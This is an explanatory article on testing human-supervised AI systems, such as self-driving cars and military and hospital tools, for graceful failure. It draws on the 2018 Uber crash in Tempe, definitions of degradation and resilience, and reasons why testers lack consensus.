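# Testing human-supervised AI systems for graceful failure

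## What is a human-supervised system with embedded AI, and what does testing one involve?

A human-supervised AI system is a machine or program in which a learned component does part of the work and a person is responsible for catching its mistakes. The best-known kind is a car that steers itself while a driver watches. Hospitals use warning tools that flag patients for a doctor to check, armed forces use software that labels objects in aerial images, and programmers let software agents edit code that they then approve. In each case the person is there because the engineers expect the AI to be wrong sometimes. When it is, safety depends on whether performance declines in a way the person can notice and handle, which engineers call graceful failure, or collapses when nobody is ready. There is "little-to-no consensus" on how to test for the difference, according to *Revising human-systems engineering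 principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), a paper on how engineering practice should adapt to AI.

Embedded AI is a learned component, such as a neural network, that affects the behavior of the larger system it is part of. In older software, programmers wrote the rules. In machine learning, developers give a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs are right, so testers have no written rules to inspect and can seldom interpret the numbers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI with hand-written rules as "just software" that ordinary software testing can cover. It reserves its new methods for learned models, in which a tiny change in input can produce a large change in output.

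The Department also separates AI from autonomy. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to do it. A conventional autopilot holds an aircraft's course without any learned component. A hospital warning tool may contain a large neural network but have almost no autonomy, because it only displays a score.

### Four supervisory roles

The supervisor is the person expected to notice and correct the system's failures. "Supervisor" can mean at least four jobs, which differ in how much time the person has to act and whether anything prompts them to do so.

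**The driver or pilot who must resume control.** This person sits at the controls while the machine drives or flies, and may have to take over within seconds, sometimes with no warning. The rest of this section uses the safety driver in a self-driving test car as its example.

**The remote assistant who answers requests.** A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat stops behind a parked lorry, and its software sends an operations centre a request to cross the line and get round. A remote assistant looks at the camera images and answers. The car can usually wait, so a quick response matters less than it does for a driver. But the assistant deals only with problems that the software passes on, and may never hear about a silent failure, which is an AI error that comes with no warning.

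Some human supervisors are professionals who receive a recommendation from the AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force, describes a model that mislabels an object that was absent from its training data. The label then informs a targeting decision. The officer who makes that decision has their own expertise and may be able to look at the image, but a wrong label can look exactly like a right one.

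An agent is software that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools. In some systems, an officer or user approves the plan first. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to tidy up a company's database, read the steps it proposes, and approve them. The supervisor has to judge actions that have not happened yet, and a mistake may be in a step that looks routine.

### The vocabulary of testing

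Testing produces evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria. For example, a test might show that a car stopped for a dummy in 48 of 50 runs, and evaluators would then decide whether 48 is enough.

NASA defines verification as showing that a finished product complies with its requirements, each written as a "shall" statement, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. A product can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements are incomplete. In a presentation for the systems engineering society INCOSE, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) include the user in validation by asking whether the product satisfies the customer's needs when representative operators use it in a representative environment. This is very important for a supervised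 system because the supervisor is one of the operators.

Developmental and operational testing differ mainly in when they happen and who takes part. In the Air Force practice that the National Academies describe, developmental testing runs alongside design and checks components, subsystems and their integration against technical specifications. Operational testing measures whether the system can accomplish its mission with the kind of people who will use it, under conditions as realistic as possible. The Air Force has traditionally kept the two separate. An aircraft must pass developmental testing before it moves on to operational testing, and failing either sends it back to the engineers. That sequence suits embedded AI poorly because developers keep retraining the model after the system is in use.

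The remaining distinction is between testing a component and testing the whole system. Take a classifier, a model that attaches labels to things. A component test runs it on labelled examples that its developers kept out of training, and counts two sorts of error. A false positive is a label that should not be there, such as "pedestrian" on a shadow. A false negative is a missing one. Two standard scores follow from the counts:

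- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct;
- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real pedestrians that get the label.

A designer can usually reduce missed detections by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A car that brakes at the slightest sign of a person will miss few people but will also brake for many shadows.

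A system can perform badly even when its components score well. The Department of Defense wants testers to characterise performance at four levels (component, subsystem, full system and mission). Its guidebook uses the term "emergent behaviour" for coherent behaviour of the whole that appears only at the higher levels and is hard to predict from the behaviour of the parts. In its example, two people talking over a line with a delay keep starting at once and then both falling silent, though inspecting either speaker would reveal no fault.

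### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself with a system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Uber was running a developmental test in an operational environment, among members of the public.

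The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had data from the car and video of the driver's face. Here are the two records side by side.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
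|---|---|---|
| about 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; label: vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar label: unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
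| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
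| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver steers | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The driver first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The labels in this record came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and not from the car's eleven cameras, although people often describe the crash as a failure of computer vision. The wrong labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for its label, so it expected a vehicle in a lane, for instance, to continue along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept restarting its prediction, treating her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian,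 and even that label would not have included a goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Steady tracking might still have revealed her path from her speed.

The driver heard nothing during those four seconds. At 1.2 seconds, the software registered an emergency, which Uber's engineers had defined as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. They had designed the software to respond to an emergency with a one-second pause, called action suppression, because they worried that false positives would make the car brake violently for nothing. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path. The driver was supposed to take over, but the system didn't signal to her that the pause had begun. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still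 prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without trying to reduce the severity of the impact.

An alert at the start of the pause would have come too late. The driver looked up about a second before impact, and the NTSB judged that by then she could not have avoided the collision. A useful warning had to come earlier, while the labels were still changing. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* identifies two design failures, the first being that Uber's designers chose not to alert the driver when the software was having trouble identifying a possible threat. The system reported no sensor or system fault at any point in the trip.

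The second failure was that nothing checked in real time whether the driver was watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme. She spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same street where the crash happened a lap later. A camera recorded all of it, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Uber had reason to look, because its video checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in the eleven months to February 2018. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. It brought the second operator back only after the crash, when it also installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

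Ordinary component testing of the perception software might well have caught it mislabeling a person with a bicycle. But such errors are normal in a system under development, and Uber had a human operator in the driver's seat as a fallback. Precision and recall don't measure whether the system alerts the operator to an error.

A test of the driver would have been even more reassuring, and Uber had in effect run one. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included a written test, a driving test and closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017. The road did not prevent her from responding either. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

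So each half looked acceptable as long as the other half worked. The engineers could leave out an early alert and hard braking because a driver would be watching. But the driver was supervising a system that seldom needed her, and people in that position tend to stop watching. Neither weakness had to be fatal on its own. An attentive driver would probably have taken over despite the wrong labels, and the incident would have been logged. If the car had braked for the woman, the driver would have faced discipline for using her phone.

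The car came with Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had switched them off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Volvo simulated its systems' response to 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors and no reaction from the driver. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the event with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These results are good reasons to think that a better machine would have saved her life, but they don't show how the machine and driver would have performed together, because neither simulation relied on a driver.

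The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. The 2023 paper instead places the main fault in missing requirements, which is the more useful reading for designing a test. The software suppressed its braking exactly as its designers intended, so verification would have passed it on that point. Verification only checks a system against its existing requirements, so it would also have missed the lack of an alert when the labels kept changing and the lack of a check on the driver's eyes, since no requirement called for either.

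Validation with representative operators could have found the gap, but only if their habits were representative as well as their skills. Uber's closed-course exercises came fairly close, but the trainees were in their second week and had good reason to expect a dummy in the road. The missing test would have used a driver well into an uneventful shift, with the automation driving and the brake suppression active.

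## What does it mean for such a system to fail gracefully?

A supervised system fails gracefully if its performance declines gradually or the damage stays contained, if the supervisor can notice in time to act, and if the system ends up in an acceptable state. No single field uses that whole definition. Its parts come from computer science, systems engineering, automated driving and the study of how organisations cope with surprises, and a tester from each field would measure something different.

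### Weaker behaviour, specified in advance

Computer scientists usually start from fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working correctly as long as failures stay within the limits its designers assumed. For instance, a storage service with three copies of every file survives the loss of any two. If failures exceed those limits, the system may stop or give wrong answers. Adding copies is only a partial remedy. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues point out in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (2007) that one software bug can strike every machine running the same program, and a manufacturing defect can affect a whole batch of disks.

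Graceful degradation is how a system behaves beyond its limits. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed describing it with a set of specifications, one for each set of constraints that the program can still satisfy. While the program can satisfy all the constraints, it must show its preferred behaviour. When something in its environment makes that impossible, a weaker specification applies, which also permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". In one of their examples, a program should take the oldest item from a queue, but if another program has locked that item, it may take the oldest unlocked one.

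These specifications can't all be ranked from strictest to most lenient, because constraints can fail in different combinations. For example, a delivery car with a working camera and lidar must finish its trip on schedule and without help. If the lidar fails, the car may drive slowly and arrive late. If the camera fails, it may ask a remote assistant about each traffic light. If both fail, it may stop. Neither arriving late nor asking for help is a weaker version of the other, so the specifications for losing one sensor can't be ranked. A tester can disable each sensor separately, then both together, and check that the car does only what the matching specification permits.

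Zhou and colleagues measure how far a storage system has degraded. If the newest version of some data is lost, their system may answer from an earlier state. If users have issued *n* commands and that state reflects *k* of them, the "degradation degree" is *n* − *k*. In their example, programmers update the Perl package in a source code collection in January and March, and the Python package in February and April. The March version of Perl then becomes unavailable. A rule that returns the whole collection to a single past date has to go back to February, which loses two updates. A rule that treats the packages as independent keeps April's Python and loses only one. Neither rule may return half of an update. Zhou and colleagues insist on this because otherwise any system could claim to degrade gracefully simply by staying on. By that standard, a vision model that kept labelling objects in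 thick fog would qualify even if its labels were wrong.

Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, counted how many combinations of broken parts a machine can survive. They treat each component as either working or failed, so *n* components have 2ⁿ combinations, and a combination is valid if the machine can still do its basic job. Their score is

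log₂(number of valid combinations) ÷ *n*.

A brittle machine that needs every part has one valid combination and scores 0, while a machine that remains somewhat useful no matter what breaks scores 1. For example, a lift's basic job is to serve every floor, work its doors and keep passengers safe. If the dispatcher (the program that decides where the lift goes next) fails, the lift stops at every floor. This is slow, but it works, and passengers can tell that something is wrong.

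In a ten-storey building this lift has 124 components, and the counting rules give it a score of about 0.86. Twelve of the components, including the drive motor and the door controller, have no substitute, so the failure of any one of them puts the lift out of service, even though the score suggests robustness. Because the score is logarithmic, 0.86 means that only about one combination in 143,000 is valid. A tester would learn more from a list of the twelve components than from the score.

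In their model, too, a failed component stops sending information, so the rest of the system can detect the loss. The model leaves out components that keep sending correctly formatted but wrong information, as embedded AI usually does when it fails. Uber's mislabelling in Tempe was this kind of failure, and switching components off one by one would not reproduce it.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 survey by Avižienis et al., provides the standard vocabulary for such cases. It calls a failure signalled if the system detects it and warns the user, and unsignalled otherwise. The detector can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. In this literature, "silent failure" means that a system delivers no output at all, which engineers often want because other components can notice it. An AI error without a warning would instead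 be an unsignalled failure.

A system is fail-safe, by one definition, if its failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent. A failure is minor if the harm it does is about as great as the benefit of correct service. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a fault. A lift can be fail-safe, because a brake that clamps when the power goes out leaves people stuck but unhurt. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational. Writers on car safety have used these labels inconsistently, so a tester should ask what the vehicle does after each fault.

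### Desirable states and safe stops

Systems engineers judge a damaged system by the state it reaches. *System Resilience*, by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, defines degrading gracefully as withstanding stress by "transitioning to desirable system state(s) after degradation". Its examples include a car's crumple zone and the deorbiting of a satellite. A crumpled car may never drive again and a deorbited satellite has no function left, but both outcomes are better than the alternatives. By Shelton and Koopman's measure, both would be complete failures because no utility remains. *System Resilience* is a little inconsistent here, since it also describes the aim as keeping partial useful function, which hardly fits the satellite.

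To test such a system, engineers write a scenario that specifies the adversity, the capability that matters, how much of that capability the system must keep, and for how long. They can then measure how much capability the system loses and how quickly it recovers. If testers need a single measure, Brtis and colleagues suggest the expected availability of the required capability, with each scenario weighted by its probability.

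In automated driving, the desirable state is called the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defined it in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised when a trip can't be completed. By June the definition had become a "stable, stopped condition" that a human driver or the automated system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. The new definition is weaker, but it makes testing much easier. Anyone can see whether a car has stopped, whereas showing that it has minimised the likelihood of a collision means comparing the stop with everything else the car could have done.

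Newer texts call this state a mitigated risk condition. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under proposed accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance does not specify where the car should stop, and its examples range from the traffic lane to the nearest parking spot. A tester makes the trip impossible to complete, perhaps by cutting off a sensor or having the driver ignore a request to take over, and records whether the car comes to a stable stop.

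### Stretching when surprised

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), David Woods of Ohio State University considers events that a system's designers did not foresee. He describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Its opposite, graceful extensibility, is the ability to stretch at those boundaries by drawing on new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. Shelton and Koopman's lift can only lose functions, but after a mass-casualty event, staff in a hospital emergency department do things they don't do on a normal day to cope with far more patients than usual.

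Woods counts an event as a surprise if it doesn't fit the system's model of the world, even if such events are common. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, but Uber's software couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of doing so. Systems also become brittle when the people who run them explain away signs that conditions have changed. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after NASA discounted evidence under pressure to keep to its schedule.

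Woods proposes measuring how close a system is to saturation, the point at which current demands use up all its capacity to respond. In an invented operations centre, ten remote assistants each need three minutes to answer a request from a robotaxi, so together they can answer at most 200 requests an hour. At 120 requests an hour, they have capacity for 80 more. At 190, they have capacity for only ten more, but they still answer nearly everything, so a log of unanswered requests would look much the same. If a power cut then adds a hundred requests an hour, the queue will grow for as long as the power is out. Comparing the remaining capacity with the demand that might come next, as Woods proposes, would have revealed the danger before any request went unanswered.

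This is the most useful part of the theory for a tester, because the theory's main definitions are circular. Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, and brittleness, in Woods's more practical definition, is too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. After a collapse, one can always say that the system had too little graceful extensibility. The evidence is mostly case studies of hospitals, accidents and large computing services, which show how people adapt but don't provide a score for comparing systems.

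The other definitions have the opposite problem. A tester can check a computing specification, an engineering scenario or a safe stop against a list of foreseen faults, and repeat the test after every software update, but the list may be incomplete. Avižienis et al. acknowledge that a specification can itself be faulty if it omits a class of faults or part of the environment. Brtis and colleagues want engineers to consider unexpected adversities too, but their requirements still name the adversity. Sometimes the response to a listed fault creates an unlisted one, as happened when Uber added a one-second pause in braking to deal with false alarms.

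Testers can't inject a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can ask outsiders to devise events that the design team hasn't seen. They can also measure how much capacity the machine and its supervisors have left when such an event occurs. Some operators of large computing services already cause small failures on purpose while customers are using the services, partly to practise for other kinds of failure. A good result in these tests makes it more likely that the system will cope with the next unexpected event, but it is very hard to say how much more likely.

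### Two systems with the same average

How a system's score falls as tasks get harder can matter more than its average score. Suppose a tester runs two systems at five increasing levels of difficulty and scores each by the share of tasks it completes correctly.

| Difficulty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
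| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A loses five points at every step, while B loses one point at a time until the top level, where it loses 61. If the specification requires at least 0.70 at every level, A passes and B fails. A tester who stopped at level 4 would have seen no sign of B's collapse and, with averages of 0.875 for A and 0.975 for B, would have picked B as both the better and the steadier system.

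How sudden a failure looks also depends on which levels the tester chooses. With a sixth condition between levels 4 and 5, B might have scored 0.65 there, and its cliff would look like a steep slope. Testers therefore need to measure suddenness on a scale that is meaningful in use, such as metres of visibility or minutes of worsening weather.

B might still be the better system. If level 5 makes up one task in a hundred and the other levels are equally common, A makes about 1,260 errors in 10,000 tasks and B makes about 310, only 65 of them at level 5. Whether B is better depends on how much harm those 65 errors do and whether someone catches them. If B could recognise level 5 tasks and ask for help before acting, it would hand them over in an orderly way instead of failing at them, even though it was no better at doing them.

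### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor may be better off with B's sudden collapse than with A's gradual decline, because a gradual decline can be hard to see. Suppose the supervisor checks 20 results at a time. As A moves from level 3 to level 4, the expected number of errors rises from three to four, a difference that chance alone would often produce. When B moves from level 4 to level 5, the expected number jumps from about one to 13. If the supervisor can recognise the errors, B's collapse is obvious within a single batch, though the first few errors may already have caused harm. A's decline could go on for weeks before anyone noticed. So a tester has to check separately whether performance falls gradually and whether people can tell that it is falling.

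If supervisors can't recognise a system's errors, a sudden increase in errors is no easier for them to notice than a gradual one. An officer looking at a mislabelled aerial image, for instance, needs a warning from the system or another view of the evidence. But warnings work only if people believe them, and supervisors learn to ignore a system that raises an alarm at every slight uncertainty.

Operators need time to act after they notice a failure. Brtis and colleagues describe a "neutral state" in which operators can safely do nothing while they work out the best response. A robotaxi waiting behind a parked lorry is usually in a neutral state, but the driver of a car travelling at 44 mph towards a pedestrian has to notice the problem, understand it and respond while it gets worse. An alert one second before impact would have signalled Uber's failure, but the failure still wouldn't have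 been graceful because the driver would have had too little time to respond.

A system that fails gracefully also has to hand its supervisor a situation that a person can manage. Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by applying more and more opposite control. The flight looks steady until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. The pilots then take over an aircraft that is already rolling, without knowing why. Woods calls it decompensation when a system uses up its capacity to respond while a disturbance keeps growing. A test that recorded only heading and altitude would show perfect performance until the autopilot disconnected, much like system B at level 4. A tester who also recorded how much of its control the autopilot was using could check whether it warned the pilots before it reached its limit.

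Whether a failure is manageable also depends on how many happen at once. If a hospital's warning tool fails for one patient, a doctor can examine that patient, but if it fails for 40 patients at three in the morning, the only doctor on duty can't examine them all, even though each case alone would be routine.

Human supervisors may be the reason a brittle system seems reliable. Woods argues in a lecture abstract, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, that systems as designed are more brittle than stakeholders realise but fail less often because people fill the gaps. If he is right, a low accident rate in service may be due more to the supervisors than to the AI. A manager who took the low rate as proof of the AI's quality might cut the number of supervisors and so raise the accident rate.

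### When stopping harms other people

Stopping is usually the safe way for a car to end a trip after a failure, but it isn't safe everywhere. An automated car that loses a sensor on a motorway at night might slow to a stop in its lane, apply the parking brake and switch on its hazard lights. It has then reached a mitigated risk condition, and its passengers may be unhurt, but a lorry driver coming round the bend behind it now has a stationary car in the way. Stopping in lane can still be the right choice, because a car that can't detect the shoulder may do more harm by trying to reach it. Whether the stop was acceptable depends on the road and on what else the car could have done.

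A tester who records only whether the car stopped will miss this, and could count a car that stopped across the exit of a fire station as a success. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on what manufacturers must report under the UN rules, noted that the text did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place or when conflicts occurred on the way there. The text also did not define an unsafe place.

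A robotaxi that stops at a dark traffic light is a nuisance, but if a whole fleet does so, it can block a district. Waymo's cars held up traffic this way during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Woods uses the term "working at cross-purposes" for cases where each unit does something sensible for itself but together they make things worse for everyone.

Stopping can also be the wrong response outside transport. If a hospital warning tool shuts down without notice, nurses may take the absence of alerts to mean that their patients are well. A software agent that halts halfway through reorganising a database can leave some records in the old form and others in the new. Zhou and colleagues rule out this kind of half-finished update. The agent would have to finish the step or undo it before stopping.

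Brtis and colleagues list the impact on other systems if this one misses its goals as an item that often belongs in a resilience requirement. A tester could also record that impact when the system meets its goals. For the car on the motorway, that means running the test with traffic behind it and counting hard braking and near misses among the other vehicles as part of the result.

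## Why is there so little agreement on how to test for it?

In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), Missy Cummings found "little-to-no consensus" on how to test whether supervised AI fails gracefully. She attributes this mainly to a lack of methods for finding out how these systems handle uncertainty.

She traces the uncertainty to three sources. The first is the environment, such as the weather, which affects any machine and which engineers have long tested for. The second is the behaviour of people, both the system's operators and those it encounters, such as pedestrians. The third is the embedded AI's blind spots, situations that the model handles badly, often because they differ from its training data. Testers can look up how often it rains in Phoenix, but they have no similar record of a model's blind spots.

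Engineers who overestimate an AI create what Cummings calls a latent functionality gap. They assume the AI can do a job, so they don't prepare anyone else to do it. When the AI falls short, a person unexpectedly has to step in, perhaps without enough time or information. Uber's test car had this gap, because the driver became responsible for identifying whatever was ahead without knowing it. A test in which the AI succeeds can't reveal such a gap.

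Cummings lists open questions about testing rather than offering a method. She asks how to measure patterns of behaviour as well as single actions, how to discover unknown biases, how to certify a system that doesn't always behave the same way, and how much risk is unreasonable for each use. Her paper is a perspective article, so its claim of "little-to-no consensus" is one expert's judgement, not a survey result. But groups of experts reached similar conclusions before and after it was published.

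### Nobody can list the inputs

Testers of ordinary software can use its written specification to divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then test a few from each group. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples rather than a written document, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

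Testers can't try every situation. Suppose a road scene has ten features, such as the lighting and a pedestrian's position, and each has five settings. That makes nearly ten million combinations, which would take more than 18 years to test at one a minute. Even then, the tests would cover only the features somebody had thought of.

In late 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, failed to detect her once she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb (Cummings, 2026, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*). Pulling over is normally a good way to end a trip after a collision. The robotaxi would have passed a test that staged a collision and checked only whether the car then reached the kerb.

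Driving examiners don't test whether people would drive off with someone under the car, because they can rely on common sense to stop most people from doing it. IDA, a US research institute that advises the Department of Defense, warns that when machines take over such tasks, testers must check explicitly for failures that human training and common sense used to prevent, but nobody has a full list of what common sense prevents.

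Cummings sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four kinds. Half were possible false detections, in which the car brakes for nothing and the vehicle behind runs into it. Another 33 percent followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 percent were missed detections and 7 percent were planning mistakes. She says designers had anticipated only the last two kinds, which made up 17 percent of the crashes. She probably overstates how unexpected the false detections were, because Uber's engineers were already worried in 2018 that false alarms would cause violent braking. The share of false detections is also partly a guess, since a car hit from behind may have braked for something real. Still, companies seem to have learned how common each kind of crash would be only by driving on public roads, even when they had foreseen the kind itself.

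Testers can't cover every case, and experts disagree about how to choose which ones to test. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report by the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS on a workshop it held in January 2021, recommends looking for anomalies and changes in the environment, and using simulation to map the boundaries. Cummings argues that testing only in simulation may never reveal some failures.

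### Updates replace the system that testers approved

At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged recent incidents and said the company had already made many changes to its software, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*. Quick fixes are good for passengers, but after each one the earlier test results apply to an older version of the software.

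The tester then has to decide how many tests to repeat. Waymo had to recall its whole fleet because its cars kept driving round stopped school buses. If engineers fixed a fault like this by retraining a neural network on more pictures of buses, the retraining could also change how the network responds to lorries. Repeating only the school bus tests might miss a new problem, but repeating every test might take so long that the next update arrives before the tests are finished.

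Cummings's 2023 paper calls for new tests, including tests with people, after any "meaningful" software change, but leaves defining "meaningful" to future work. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the wider Air Force study, recommends a short operational test before each substantive update to a safety-critical military system goes into service. Its committee expects that later versions will usually need less testing.

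That expectation could be dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that people treated the aircraft as mature because 737s had flown for more than fifty years, even though its new control software was nothing like the old software and was not ready. The new software did not use machine learning, but a tester could make the same mistake with the tenth version of a neural network.

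An update can change the supervisor too. If an update makes a car brake for a shadow once a month instead of once a day, the AI is better, but the driver loses a daily reminder to pay attention. Earlier tests of the driver are then out of date, even if the update didn't change anything the driver sees or uses.

### Supervisors differ and adapt

Many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check effectively whether people will do so, according to Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, which summarizes a session at an international meeting in Seoul. They point out that an AI that is 95 percent reliable may do worse in practice than one that is 90 percent reliable if people struggle to make up for its failures.

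Nobody can predict how many errors will remain after human supervision from an AI's reliability alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 100 tasks, one AI makes five errors and another makes ten. Supervisors catch only one of the first AI's errors, because they are hard to spot, and eight of the second AI's. Four errors then remain in the first system and two in the second. But people also overrule machines that are right. If the second AI's supervisors wrongly overruled 3 percent of its 90 correct outputs, they would add 2.7 errors, for a total of 4.7. The second system would then be worse, provided that the first AI's supervisors never made this mistake.

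These human rates are hard to measure. Testers can run a model on a million images, but Helmer and colleagues expect tests of most systems to have tens of human participants at best. ARLIS hoped in 2021 that simulated operators would let testers explore difficult cases without putting real operators at risk. Three years later, Helmer and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet do such modelling in a validated way.

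People also change as they get used to a system. The driver in Tempe passed her training and later stopped watching the road. Other supervisors come to ignore the machine instead. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried several times to automate air operations planning, but the programme that equips the Air Force's operations centres never adopted the tools. ARLIS reports, on anecdotal evidence, that operators didn't understand or trust the plans. Accurate tests of the same person in the first week and the sixth month could therefore give opposite results.

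### A reliable AI hides its supervisor's weaknesses

Testers can see how a supervisor handles an AI error only when the AI makes one. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 hours of driving. To observe responses to 50 of these errors, a tester would need about 500,000 hours, or 57 years of non-stop driving. If the AI became ten times as reliable, it would take 570 years. Uber's driver could likewise complete many trips without facing a dangerous error.

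Data from everyday use is of limited help because it can leave out the most important failures, those that neither the AI nor the driver notices. Some developers save recordings when the driver and the AI disagree, according to the 2023 National Academies study. This is an efficient way to find the errors that drivers catch. But if the AI misses a pedestrian while the driver is looking at a phone, neither reacts, so there is no disagreement to record. Such a failure would appear in the data only if it ended in a crash.

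Testers can cause errors deliberately rather than wait for them. But people who expect errors watch more closely, and a planted error on a hospital ward or a public road could hurt someone. Testers therefore often have to choose between realistic conditions with hardly any failures and artificial conditions with many. Two competent testers could choose differently and get results that are hard to compare.

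### Each field measures something different

Each field would test the software that labels objects in aerial images differently. Machine learning researchers would measure its accuracy on images that weren't in its training data. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, might track officers' eyes or ask them about fatigue and overload. A safety engineer would list the ways the software could contribute to a disaster, such as a strike on a school, and estimate how likely each one is. Military operational testers would ask whether an ordinary unit using the software could accomplish its mission. These tests can miss each other's problems. If the software got 97 percent of labels right, its accuracy score would be the same whether officers caught the wrong labels or approved nearly all of them.

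The fields also work on very different scales. The 2025 National Academies study contrasts the 97 percent accuracy of a 2019 vision model, a 3 percent error rate, with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers commonly expect of a whole system. The model's error rate is about thirty million times as high, though the comparison is rough because the model's errors are counted per image and aviation engineers usually state error rates per hour of flight. Test data may not even be accurate enough to measure the model's error rate. Cummings's 2023 paper cites a study of ten major datasets which found that, on average, 3.4 percent of the labels were wrong, so a perfect model would score only about 97 percent on such data.

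Safety engineers often make up for an unreliable part by adding an independent safeguard. If an AI and its supervisor each miss one hazard in 100, together they miss one in 10,000, as long as their misses are unrelated. The chipmaker NVIDIA told the Air Force study's committee that engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two neural networks this way, because both may fail for the same reason. A person and an AI can also fail together. Thick fog blinds both a camera and a driver, and a driver who has learned to rely on the AI may be looking away when it fails.

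Fields differ on whether the human supervisor counts as a safeguard. The regulation chapter of the 2025 National Academies report notes that AI tools for medical imaging commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. In many other safety-critical fields, engineers have to show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention. Someone testing an imaging tool would therefore have good reason to study the doctor, while someone testing under the stricter rule might leave people out of the test.

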